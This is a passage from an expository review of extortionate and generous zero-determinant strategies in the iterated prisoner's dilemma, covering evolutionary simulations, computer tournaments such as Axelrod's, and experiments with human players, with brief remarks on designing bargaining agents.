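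In matching pennies, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, this cut DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. M-FOS and a related shaping agent also gained less against it. But players can't both gain by cooperating in matching pennies, so a player can refuse to be exploited without losing a worthwhile deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter's gain doesn't equal its victim's loss, and training that rewards suspicion could make a learner defect on honest partners.

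Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds overall and in 99.8 per cent by the end, and copies from different training runs behaved similarly. But the same agent exploited the naive learner, so cooperation between copies does not show how it would treat an honest partner that learns differently.

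## Extortion and generosity in evolving populations

In most evolutionary models, each player uses one strategy against every other member of a population, without adapting it as a naive learner would. Strategies with higher average scores become more common because their users have more offspring or because other players copy them.

Hilbe and colleagues use the same copying rule as Stewart and Plotkin. A randomly chosen player compares its average payoff with another player's and adopts that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sΔ)), where Δ is the other player's lead and s, the selection strength, sets how much that lead matters. When s is zero, the probability is 1/2 regardless of payoffs. Players also occasionally mutate, switching to a random new strategy.

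A strategy that spreads therefore meets its own copies more often, which hurts extortioners because they earn only P from each other.

### How extortioners reduce their own income

In a large population where some players use Extort-2 and the rest always cooperate, an Extort-2 player earns 3.5 against a cooperator and 1 against another Extort-2 player. A cooperator earns 3 against another cooperator and 2.25 against an Extort-2 player.

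| Share of Extort-2 players | Extort-2 averages | Cooperators average |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.10 | 3.25 | 2.93 |
| 2/7 (0.29) | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| Close to 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

Extort-2 spreads when rare but stops at two sevenths of the population. With an extortion factor of 10, extortioners would reach 78 per cent, but everyone's average payoff would fall to 1.68. Other strategies can invade both mixtures. In the first, a player who always defects would earn 3.86, more than anyone already there.

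A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it scores higher against itself than any rare mutant scores against it, or, when those scores are equal, if it scores higher against the mutant than the mutant scores against itself. Adami and Hintze point out that extortion is not evolutionarily stable at any finite extortion factor, because extortioners score only P against each other, while a mutant that cooperates with them scores slightly more.

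Adami and Hintze also show that a strategy can win every match and still die out. Their main example is an equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent, including its own copies, to an average of 2. It beats WSLS by 2.45 to 2, but WSLS players earn 3 from each other. In a mixed population, both strategies therefore earn 2 against equalizers, and WSLS earns more than the equalizer does against WSLS players. WSLS took over from every starting mixture they tried, even when nine players in ten were equalizers.

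Mutation creates a further problem for ZD strategies because a random change to one of their probabilities usually breaks the payoff relation. Adami and Hintze filled simulated populations of 1,024 players with the equalizer and let its probabilities mutate. Mutation kept producing non-ZD players, and over about 500 generations the equalizer evolved into a forgiving cooperator that it would have beaten in a contest without mutation.

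### Why a very small population is different

In a population of two, a player's only competitor is its opponent, so whoever wins the match is more likely to spread. Under the usual payoffs, an extortioner never loses a match in the long run. This advantage disappears quickly as the population grows.

If one of M players uses WSLS and the others extort with factor χ, the WSLS player gets some surplus w from each of its M − 1 matches. Each extortioner gets χw from its match with the WSLS player and nothing from its other matches, so its average surplus is χw/(M − 1). The WSLS player therefore does better when M > 1 + χ, so four players are enough when χ = 2. Hilbe and colleagues give M > 1 + χ as the condition for WSLS to outscore extortioners in any mixture of the two.

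When Hilbe and colleagues allowed mutants to use any memory-one strategy, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten players. In larger populations, players' strategies came to resemble win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), and average payoffs rose.

### A step from defection to cooperation

Extortion can still help cooperation get started. Hilbe and colleagues first simulated populations whose players could either always defect or play WSLS, in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. These populations spent most of their time defecting, whatever their size. When the researchers added extortioners with an extortion factor of 2, WSLS became the most common strategy in sufficiently large populations.

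With the usual payoffs, a lone WSLS player among defectors cooperates in every second round and averages 0.5, while the defectors earn 1 from each other, so WSLS rarely spreads. An extortioner among defectors also earns 1, so extortioners can replace defectors by chance. Once they have, a lone WSLS player earns 1.63 against Extort-2 while the extortioners earn 1 from each other, so WSLS can enter the population.

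TFT has the same effect in these simulations, so cooperation does not depend specifically on extortion. Extortioners were never the most common strategy. Hilbe and colleagues likewise found in their study of adaptive dynamics that extortion in large populations is a temporary stage between selfish and generous strategies in a longer cycle.

### Why generous strategies spread

A generous ZD player never outscores its opponent, but its strategy can still spread through a population. Suppose a single generous player with a factor of 1.5 enters a large population of Extort-2 players. The lines enforced by the two strategies cross where the generous player earns 1.5 and the extortioner earns 2. Extortioners earn only 1 from each other, so the generous player's average is higher than theirs and its strategy spreads. The advantage persists as generous players become common, because they earn 3 from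 each other while the remaining extortioners earn 2 from them.

Stewart and Plotkin asked when a generous population can also keep newcomers out. In a population of N players, a mutation that makes no difference to payoffs eventually takes over with probability 1/N. They call a strategy evolutionarily robust if no mutant has a better chance than that of replacing it. When selection is weak, a resident Y is robust against a mutant X if

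(N − 2)s_XX + (2N − 1)s_XY ≤ (N + 1)s_YX + 2(N − 2)s_YY,

where s_XY is X's average payoff against Y.

In a large population, this compares the two strategies' average payoffs when mutants make up a third of the players. If the mutant X falls short of R by u when it plays Y, Y's generous strategy makes Y fall short by χu. The most dangerous mutants cooperate fully with their own copies, so they lose u in two thirds of their matches and nothing in the rest. The residents lose χu in one third of theirs. Y therefore does at least as well as X if χ is no more than 2.

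For a population of exactly N, the same calculation gives

χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

| Population size N | Largest robust generous factor |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 1.97 |
| Limit as N grows | 2 |

The factor must also be above 1, so TFT, whose factor is exactly 1, is not robust. A population of two has no robust generous strategy. In larger populations, a generous player can accept a shortfall up to nearly twice the opponent's and still be robust. The result holds against mutants with any length of memory, because the proof relies only on the fact that no pair of players can average more than R each.

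Stewart and Plotkin also prove that, in any population of more than two, some robust generous strategy can replace any ZD strategy with a baseline below R. They simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that started with extortionate strategies and allowed only ZD mutants, and the average baseline rose from P towards R. When they allowed every memory-one strategy, larger populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. This is compatible with Hilbe and colleagues' earlier finding that selection does not favour ZD strategies as a class, because robust generous strategies make up only a small part of that class.

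The robustness condition assumes weak selection and error-free play. *The Art of War* (Lee, Harper and Fryer, 2015) tested a generous ZD strategy in populations of 100 with stronger selection and a 5 per cent chance of error on each move. A single unconditional cooperator took over a generous population about 21 times as often as a neutral mutant would. Errors make generous players punish one another, while unconditional cooperators lose less from them. The takeover leaves cooperation vulnerable, since a single defector replaced the unconditional cooperators about 59 times as often as a neutral mutant would. The tested strategy had a factor of 2, slightly above the limit of 1.97, but that small excess is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

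### When players meet only their neighbours

In the models so far, every player plays every other player. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) placed 100 players on a square grid, where each played only its four neighbours. When a player died, a copy of one of its neighbours took its place, and neighbours with higher payoffs were slightly more likely to be copied. Neighbours on the grid are often copies of each other, which helps cooperators and hurts extortioners.

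The population contained unconditional cooperators, extortioners and players using PSO Gambler, a machine-optimized unbending strategy against which an extortioner earns less the larger the share it demands. The formulas that Chen and colleagues derived give these long-run shares for the usual payoffs:

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioners, with cooperators only | Extortioners, with all three types | Cooperators, all three types | Unbending players, all three types |
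|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 23% | 37% | 39% |
| 4 | 44% | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| 10 | 47% | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Limit as χ grows | 50% | 28% | 33% | 39% |

If payoffs made no difference, each type's share would be 50 per cent in the first column of results and 33 per cent in the others. When cooperators are the only other type, the extortioners' share approaches half as they demand more. When unbending players are also present, it stays below a third however much the extortioners demand. Unbending players and cooperators earn 3 from each other, so neither has an advantage, but extortioners replace unbending players less easily.

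The formulas hold only when selection is very weak and mutations are rare. The grid also contained no players who always defect, so the results do not show whether the cooperators, about a third of the population, would survive if defectors appeared.

### Two separate populations

Extortioners never meet each other if they belong to one population and all their partners belong to another. But once their partners cooperate, extortioners gain by switching to always defecting, which would end the cooperation. The extorting population therefore keeps its advantage only if it evolves slowly.

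Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts (organisms that live in or on it). Hosts played the repeated donation game with their own symbionts, and all began by always cooperating. When both populations evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they gained at first by cooperating less. Over time, the hosts evolved extortionate strategies that made cooperation the symbionts' best reply, and the hosts finished with more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average.

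Biologists call this the Red King effect, in which the population that evolves more slowly gets the larger share. A committed extortioner has the same advantage over a partner who adapts, except that no host decides to commit. Hilbe and colleagues illustrate the effect with two typical runs, which show that lasting extortion can evolve but not how often it does.

They mention buyers and sellers as another example of two distinct groups. By analogy, manufacturers that rarely revise their purchasing rules might extort suppliers that adjust to every contract. But a supplier can look for another customer, whereas a symbiont stays with its host for life, so the simulation is not a model of a market.

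### Strategies that recognise their own copies

Extortioners in a single population could also avoid hurting each other if they recognised their own kind. Adami and Hintze gave their equalizer a tag, a visible mark that let it cooperate with its copies and use its usual strategy on everyone else. The tagged equalizer earns 3 from its copies. Against players who always defect it earns 0.75, less than the 1 that defectors earn from each other. It takes over if it starts with more than 20 per cent of the population.

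A tagged Extort-2 would do even better, because recognizing its copies removes the main weakness of extortion in a single population. It earns 1 against defectors, the same as they earn against each other, and 3 against its copies, so it has the advantage whatever share of the population it starts with.

The advantage shrinks if the opponents can also recognise their own kind. Against defectors who cooperate among themselves, the tagged equalizer must make up 69 per cent of the population before it can take over, and a tagged Extort-2 would have to make up half. Adami and Hintze expect opponents to copy the tag, after which the tag would no longer identify anyone.

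Players don't need tags if they can recognise copies of themselves from their moves. Lee and colleagues built a player called IP₀ that spends its first ten rounds with each opponent choosing the moves that reveal the most about the opponent's strategy. A copy would choose its moves by the same rule, so an unexpected move suggests a stranger. IP₀ then cooperates with apparent copies and chooses whatever strategy puts its own group furthest ahead of the others. It often cooperates with strangers while its group is small and defects against them once its group is large. A single IP₀ player took over populations of each of six memory-one strategies, including the extortionate and generous ZD strategies, more often than a neutral mutant would, and none of the six ever replaced IP₀.

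In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found that self-recognition can arise without anyone designing it. They compared 164 computer strategies in populations of 2 to 14, with matches of 200 rounds. After each set of matches, the simulation copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and removed another at random. An extortionate strategy called ZD-Extort-4 ranked 16th at taking over a population of two but 145th in a population of 14. The generous ZDGTFT-2 rose from 112th to 70th, so it outranked ZD-Extort-4 in the larger populations but was still far from the best strategy available.

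Knight and colleagues' model comes closer than the others to AI agents that developers copy or replace according to performance, because it included players produced by machine learning, though these were small programs, not language models. Players trained to earn a high total payoff usually didn't defect first, and they were among the best at taking over other populations. Knight and colleagues also trained three players to maximize how often their strategy took over a population in which it started with half the members.

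Two of those three developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that identifies copies of the same strategy. One of them cooperates twice, defects once, and continues to cooperate only if its partner has made the same moves. In populations of 14, these two ranked second and third at keeping other strategies out, behind a strategy whose designer had built in a handshake. They cooperated with their own copies but defected against almost every other strategy, including those that would have cooperated with them throughout.

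## Results of computer tournaments

In a round-robin tournament, every strategy plays every other one, and the highest average score wins. Strategies don't reproduce, so each meets its own copy at most once and gains little from recognising it. An extortioner therefore doesn't meet more and more of its own kind, as it would in an evolving population, and its score depends on how many of the other entrants give in.

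### Axelrod's two tournaments

Around 1980, Robert Axelrod invited academics and members of the public to submit programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first tournament attracted 14 entries. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that cooperated at random half the time. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, this time without telling entrants how long the matches would last. TFT won again.

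Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat (TFT) succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates against defection, forgives a partner who returns to cooperation, doesn't try to outscore its partner, and is simple enough for others to understand.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran that tournament 25,000 times using the original programs. TFT won 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won 31 per cent. It plays much like TFT but can escape from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile, and if so it starts defecting. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so Borufsen could have won with different random numbers.

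The programs from the first tournament are lost. A post on the blog Un peu de math describes a rerun with approximate versions of them, in which tit for tat came eighth, though the top eight all scored about the same.

### How a strategy can lose its matches and win the tournament

Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament of 19 strategies in 2012. The generous strategy ZDGTFT-2 had the highest total score, although it won few matches. Extort-2 had a low total score despite winning many matches.

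Hard Joss, another entrant, plays like TFT, except that it defects one time in ten when TFT would cooperate. Its unprovoked defections against TFT lead to permanent mutual defection, just as Extort-2's do, so each player averages 1 in the long run. Extort-2 also averages 1 against Hard Joss.

ZDGTFT-2, a generous strategy with the vector (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), sometimes cooperates after a defection, which restarts cooperation. It averages 2.35 against Hard Joss, which averages 2.67. ZDGTFT-2 loses the match but earns more than twice as much as TFT or Extort-2 would against Hard Joss. In Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, ZDGTFT-2 cooperated in about 86 per cent of its moves and TFT in 73 per cent.

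Reruns of this tournament may not match the original exactly. According to the Axelrod Library's *Overview of past Tournaments*, the published paper does not fully describe some strategies, so programmers have had to guess the details from the strategies' names and from classical definitions. The Axelrod library is an open collection of prisoner's dilemma programs, and most recent tournaments use it.

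### Extort-2 among 204 strategies

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 204 strategies from the library. These are some of the results:

| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
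| PSO Gambler Mem1 | 4 | 2.91 | 21% | 13% |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| TFT | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |
| Handshake | 204 | 1.81 | 87% | 74% |

Extort-2 won 85 per cent of its matches but finished fifth from the bottom, because both sides scored little in most of the matches it won. It spent 65 per cent of its rounds in mutual defection and scored hardly more than a player who always defects. It would have averaged 3.5 if every opponent had always cooperated. TFT won no matches, but its surplus was twice as large as Extort-2's.

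Demanding a larger share didn't help. An extortioner with a factor of 4 also averaged 1.82, and one with a factor of 3 averaged 1.81. The enforced relation implies that opponents averaged about 1.41 against Extort-2 and about 1.2 against the extortioner with a factor of 4, so the latter's larger share came from a smaller surplus.

Knight and colleagues also estimated how closely each strategy's play against each opponent resembled extortion. Extort-2 played much the same way against almost everyone. The top scorers cooperated with each other, but their play came closer to extortion against low-ranking opponents, and they often ended up in mutual defection with the very weakest. Knight and colleagues conclude that these strategies extort weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones.

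This is a looser kind of extortion than Press and Dyson's. The top scorers don't hold any opponent to a fixed ratio, and their behaviour resembles extortion only in some matches.

### Strategies trained for a high score

The top strategies in that tournament came from an earlier paper by Harper, Knight and colleagues, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). They automatically adjusted several types of program, including lookup tables, small neural networks and finite state machines, to score as highly as possible against a large collection of opponents. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, for example, looks up its move in a 64-entry table, using the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves.

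Harper and colleagues ran 50,000 tournaments among 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match. Trained strategies took the first 11 places. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 came first with an average score of 2.96, although it won only about 48 of its 175 matches. Always Defect won about 162 and Extort-2 about 146. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most wins.

The trained strategies had an advantage because they had practised against many of the same opponents, but their behaviour is still informative. The best ones never defected first but quickly retaliated against opponents that did. Training for a high score did not produce extortionate ZD strategies, though Harper and colleagues suggest that training to maximise the lead over the opponent might.

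PSO Gambler Mem1 shows how one simple rule can treat opponents very differently. Its move depends only on the last round, and its probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are about (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). With TFT or a generous partner, it cooperates in every round, and both earn 3. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, it cooperates in only a fifth of the rounds and averages 2.70 to the opponent's 1.21, so its surplus is about eight times as large. Extort-2 averages 2.47 against the same opponent, because it has to cooperate often enough to keep the ratio of surpluses at two to one.

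The same rule can also harm an honest partner. If PSO Gambler Mem1 defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, it keeps defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. In each of those rounds it earns 5 points, which count in its favor in a tournament, and the partner earns nothing.

### When moves go wrong

Harper and colleagues repeated their tournament with a 5 per cent chance that any move would be flipped. The best average score fell from 2.96 to 2.57. DBS won, a strategy that a human had designed to cope with such errors by modelling how its opponent behaves. Two strategies trained with the same level of noise came second and third.

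Noise also made winning matches more compatible with scoring well. Spiteful TFT, which plays TFT until the opponent defects twice in a row and then defects forever, won about 155 of its 175 matches and ranked ninth by score. Harsh strategies give up fewer points when errors have already disrupted much of the cooperation around them.

Errors also change the results for Axelrod's original entrants. Knight and colleagues found that errors in just 1 per cent of moves lowered the average rate of cooperation from 75 to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but finished ahead of TFT. The comparison is a little unfair to the 1980 entrants, who had no reason to prepare for errors.

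### Thousands of randomly chosen fields

A single tournament may happen to suit its winner, so Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments for *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. For each trial they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a pool of 195, then ran four tournaments with them: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings. Their main analysis excludes tournaments in which the probability of noise or of a random ending exceeded 10 per cent.

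No strategy came first under all these conditions. A trained strategy had the best median rank in the standard tournaments, DBS in the noisy ones, and another trained strategy in those with random endings. Raider was best in tournaments with both noise and random endings, but did not rank in the top 15 under any other condition. A finite state machine that Harper and colleagues had trained with 5 per cent noise ranked in the top four in all four types of tournament.

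Glynatsi and colleagues used these results to revise Axelrod's advice:

| Axelrod's advice | Glynatsi and colleagues' version |
|---|---|
| Never defect first | Follow this when there is no noise or matches are long |
| Retaliate, then forgive | Retaliate readily in short matches and be generous when there is noise |
| Don't try to outscore the partner | Be a little envious |
| Don't be too clever | Complex strategies can do well |
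| (no equivalent) | Adapt to the other entrants |

The last item refers mainly to how often a strategy cooperates. In most types of tournament, the winner typically cooperated about as often as the average entrant. TFT tends to do this automatically because it copies each opponent. This may help explain its early success. Following the advice deliberately is harder, because a player must first know how cooperative the others are.

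These traits are only associated with rank, and the models that Glynatsi and colleagues fitted explained between 37 and 54 per cent of the variation in rank. Across all entrants, strategies that cooperated more readily after being exploited tended to rank lower, and those that forgave nearly everything did badly. Yet many tournament winners still cooperated about half the time after being exploited, whereas TFT never does.

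Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that extortionate ZD strategies miss the top ranks because they try to exploit everyone and have too short a memory to return to cooperation with strong opponents. However, PSO Gambler Mem1 ranked tenth in their standard tournaments while remembering only one round, which counts against the memory explanation. The enforced ratio itself is a more likely handicap, because an extortioner can't maintain it without provoking opponents that retaliate.

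### How much a ranking depends on the entrants

TFT won Axelrod's second tournament. In Harper and colleagues' 50,000 tournaments, it ranked 69th among the 204 strategies and never won. Its rule was the same each time, but the field in Axelrod's second tournament suited it better, partly because many entrants knew that TFT had won the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with strategies like it.

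TFT usually still wins when a few strategies are added to that field. Knight and colleagues tried every way of adding up to four of 209 other strategies, and TFT won between 61 and 85 per cent of the resulting tournaments, depending on how many they added. But when they added all of Stewart and Plotkin's strategies, ZDGTFT-2 came first with a score of 2.83 and TFT came fourth with 2.81. In a field of 272 that combined the 1980 programs with the whole library, Borufsen's program did best of Axelrod's original entrants, finishing 16th.

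The low rank of extortionate strategies also depends on the other players, and extortion would rank first if they were all compliant. Suppose that every partner either cooperates fully with an extortioner or refuses completely, and that all of them would cooperate with an honest player. Extort-2 then earns 3.5 from those who accept and 1 from those who refuse, while an honest player earns 3 from everyone. Extort-2 does better only if more than 80 per cent of partners accept. For a very large extortion factor, the threshold falls towards 60 per cent, but accepting then leaves a partner with almost nothing.

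### What this means for a bargaining agent

The most widely applicable lesson is that the goal a designer sets for an agent affects whether it cooperates. If a manufacturer rewards its purchasing agent for getting a better deal than each supplier, the agent does best with Always Defect or a similar strategy, and it ends up with very few worthwhile deals. An agent rewarded for its own total return has a reason to keep cooperating, even with a supplier who gains slightly more.

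The exact rankings are less useful. The library contains many strategies that no real negotiator would resemble, such as repeating a fixed cycle of moves whatever the other side does. Part of the top scorers' lead over TFT comes from exploiting such opponents. A designer would learn more by testing an agent against strategies that resemble its likely partners, with a realistic error rate, and checking whether the results hold when the mix of strategies changes. Tests with language models as players are different because those players can also respond to words.

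Tournament rules also make exploitation less risky than it is in business. In Harper and colleagues' tournaments, players could not recognise an opponent, see other matches or remember anything from one match to the next. A strategy could therefore take advantage of an unconditional cooperator without losing any later deals. A supplier exploited this way can warn others or refuse to renew the contract.

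PSO Gambler Mem1's response to its own mistakes also shows that an agent can get a high total score without treating honest partners well. Designers who care about how an agent treats such partners need to measure it separately, by pairing the agent with partners who cooperate apart from occasional errors and recording those partners' scores.

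## Experiments with human players

People often turn down an unequal deal even when accepting it would earn them more. Five experiments published between 2014 and 2021 tested how people respond to extortion and whether they practise it themselves. Students played for money in all five. Four used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in the usual proportions, so this section gives their results in points. One point was worth 10 cents in the three German experiments.

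### Students against a hidden program

For the 2014 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues recruited 60 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing how many to expect. The students were told that they would have the same randomly assigned "co-player" throughout, but not whether this was a person. Six at a time sat behind partitions in the same room, so many probably thought they were playing each other. The Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful* describes them as unaware that they faced a program.

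Each program followed one of four ZD strategies, either extortionate or generous, with a factor of 3 (strong) or 1.5 (mild). The strong extortioner opened with defection and then played (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0). The student's best reply to all four strategies was full cooperation. This would have earned the student 1.9 points a round against the strong extortioner, which would have earned 3.7, and 2.5 against the mild extortioner, which would have earned 3.3. With a generous program, both sides would have earned 3.

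| Program | Students | Program's average | Students' average | Students cooperated | Program cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | 16 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 30% | 17% |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | 14 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 40% | 31% |
| Mild generosity (χ = 1.5) | 14 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 65% | 70% |
| Strong generosity (χ = 3) | 16 | 2.37 | 2.80 | 70% | 79% |

The extortioners outscored 29 of their 30 opponents and tied with the other, a student who cooperated only once in 60 rounds. But no extortioner averaged as many as 3 points, while five of the generous programs averaged exactly 3. Overall, the generous programs earned 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones.

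The gap in cooperation widened as the game went on. Students facing a generous program cooperated in 53 per cent of the first ten rounds and 76 per cent of the last ten. With an extortioner, the rate rose only from 30 to 40 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, 10 of the 30 students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program. Four students cooperated fully with an extortioner in those rounds. They said afterwards that they had hoped to establish mutual cooperation, although most had noticed that the other side was somewhat more selfish.

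### Fairness or plain reciprocity

Students lost money by refusing to cooperate. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 0.11 points less per round, while the program earned 0.29 less. Hilbe and colleagues regard such refusals as costly punishment, with a ratio of damage to cost close to that used in other punishment experiments.

The researchers doubt that the students simply had too little time to find the best reply, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. The rewards were even smaller with the strong generous program, where students who cooperated 10 percentage points more often earned only 0.06 points more. Yet students cooperated with it more than twice as often as with the strong extortioner. In a questionnaire, more than half of the students said that a concern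 for equality had affected their decisions.

The students' round-by-round choices suggest a simpler mechanism, which may operate alongside a concern for fairness. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it defected, and these rates varied fairly little from one program to another. In a long game, a player who responded only to the program's last move, at exactly these rates, would cooperate in about 33 per cent of rounds with the strong extortioner and 65 per cent with the strong generous program. The real students' rates were 30 and 70 per cent.

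So the students could have resisted extortion without recognising it, much as tit-for-tat does. The drawback is that an honest partner who defects by mistake gets the same uncooperative response as an extortioner.

### Longer games against a known program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the same strong extortionate and strong generous strategies against 256 students at Zhejiang University in China. Half the students played 60 rounds and half played 500. Half learned that their opponent was "a fixed computer program", while the others learned only that they had a fixed opponent. Crossing these two conditions with the two strategies gave eight groups of 32. The students had pen and paper to record every round.

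| Condition | Which program earned more | Human cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds, not told | Generous | No clear trend |
| 60 rounds, told | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 rounds, not told | Generous | Fell |
| 500 rounds, told | Extortionate | Rose |

In the 500-round games in which students knew they faced a program, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with both, in 68 per cent of rounds with the extortioner and 65 per cent with the generous program. With the extortioner, their cooperation rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred. The extortioner averaged more than 3 points in half of its games, and its average across all games was 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

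The enforced relation implies that students averaged about 1.65 points against this extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. The generous program scored lower than the extortioner here because it absorbs three quarters of the combined shortfall whenever the students don't cooperate fully. A generous program outscores an extortionate one only if it elicits considerably more cooperation, which it did in the German experiment. Here it elicited no more than extortion did.

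### Why the two experiments disagree

The German and Chinese experiments differed in country, students, record-keeping and pay, as well as in length and in what the students knew. Wang and colleagues also ran 60-round games without mentioning a computer. These games closely matched the German design and gave the same result, so it is unlikely that Chinese students were simply more willing to accept extortion.

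Neither more time nor more information was enough on its own. Students who weren't told about the program cooperated less and less with the extortioner over 500 rounds, which suggests that the German students didn't refuse only because they had too little time to learn. When students had the information but no extra time, the generous program no longer scored higher than the extortioner, but students still cooperated with it more.

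Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness and reciprocity from a machine. Students who knew about the program were more willing to cooperate after it had defected, which would help them discover that cooperating increased their payoff. This fits the reciprocity mechanism, because a player who answers every defection with defection rarely learns what continued cooperation would earn.

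But students who were told they faced "a fixed computer program" learned both that no person would benefit from their losses or suffer from their refusal, and that the opponent would not change. Either would be a reason to stop resisting, since the students may have felt no need to punish a machine or seen no point in bargaining with a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who followed a fixed strategy. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some subjects that they face a program that adapts and others that they face a person who has committed to a rule.

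The comparison of lengths has a similar problem. Students knew that the game would end with probability 0.1 after each round beyond the planned 60 or 500, so those in the long games also had more rounds ahead of them from the start. Cooperation already differed between the long and short games during the first 60 rounds, when both groups had had the same amount of practice, so more time to learn can't be the whole explanation.

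### A bonus for being ahead

Programs cannot show whether people would choose to extort. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired 102 first-year biology students in Kiel for 49 rounds, without telling them the number of rounds. Fifteen control pairs played the ordinary game. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner, and both knew who that player was. In another 18 pairs, either player could win the bonus. To discourage endless mutual defection, every pair could also earn €5 per player by earning more than €0.30 a round.

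| | No bonus | Bonus open to one player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Average points per round | 2.31 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |

When only one player could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players finished at least 10 per cent ahead, compared with 2 of their 18 partners. Becks and Milinski identified 19 players in the two bonus groups whose play resembled extortion. When their partners cooperated more, both sides earned more, but the extortioners gained more than the partners did. The partners often defected in return, so the extortioners earned less from the game itself than control-group players whose play looked generous, and only the bonus made extortion worthwhile.

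Becks and Milinski had expected the extortioners to become more cooperative under this pressure. But after a partner cooperated, the extortioners in both bonus groups cooperated no more often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. In the group where only one player could win the bonus, they cooperated less often in the later rounds.

The size of the bonus largely explains this. Steady cooperation for 49 rounds pays €14.70, while a player who averages 1.9 points and wins the bonus gets about €19.30. The partner can also do little to take the bonus away. If one player defects once on a cooperating partner and both then defect for the remaining 48 rounds, the totals are €5.30 and €4.80, so the first player is still just over 10 per cent ahead and wins the €10. Refusal would cost both players the €5 payment, but the extortioner would still collect the larger prize. With the bonus included,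 the game was no longer really the prisoner's dilemma that the point payoffs describe.

The evidence that these players used extortionate strategies is weaker than the evidence that they were competitive. To count as a possible extortioner, a player had to finish at least 10 per cent ahead of a partner who had not earned less in the period of most cooperation. This criterion selects players who already show part of the extortionate pattern. Becks and Milinski acknowledge that the behaviour was not strict extortion as Press and Dyson define it, and some of these players scored below their partners when cooperation was low.

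After the game, students rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Extortioners who alone could win the bonus received an average rating of 5.1 and gave their partners 2.8. The generous-looking players in the control group received 2.0. Nobody in the experiment could act on these ratings by leaving.

### The power to replace a partner

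In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) tested the effect of letting only one side leave. The participants were 167 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. In each group, a central player played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. In 17 groups the partners stayed the same. In the other 29, a third partner waited without earning anything, and after every ten rounds the central player could replace one of the active partners with the waiting one. Everyone saw all the moves, and nobody knew how long the game would last.

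With fixed partners, central players averaged 2.07 points per interaction and their partners 1.88. Being able to replace a partner raised the central players' average to 2.43, while active partners averaged 1.94. Partners who had cooperated in half the rounds or fewer had a 51 per cent chance of being replaced, compared with 17 per cent for those who had cooperated more.

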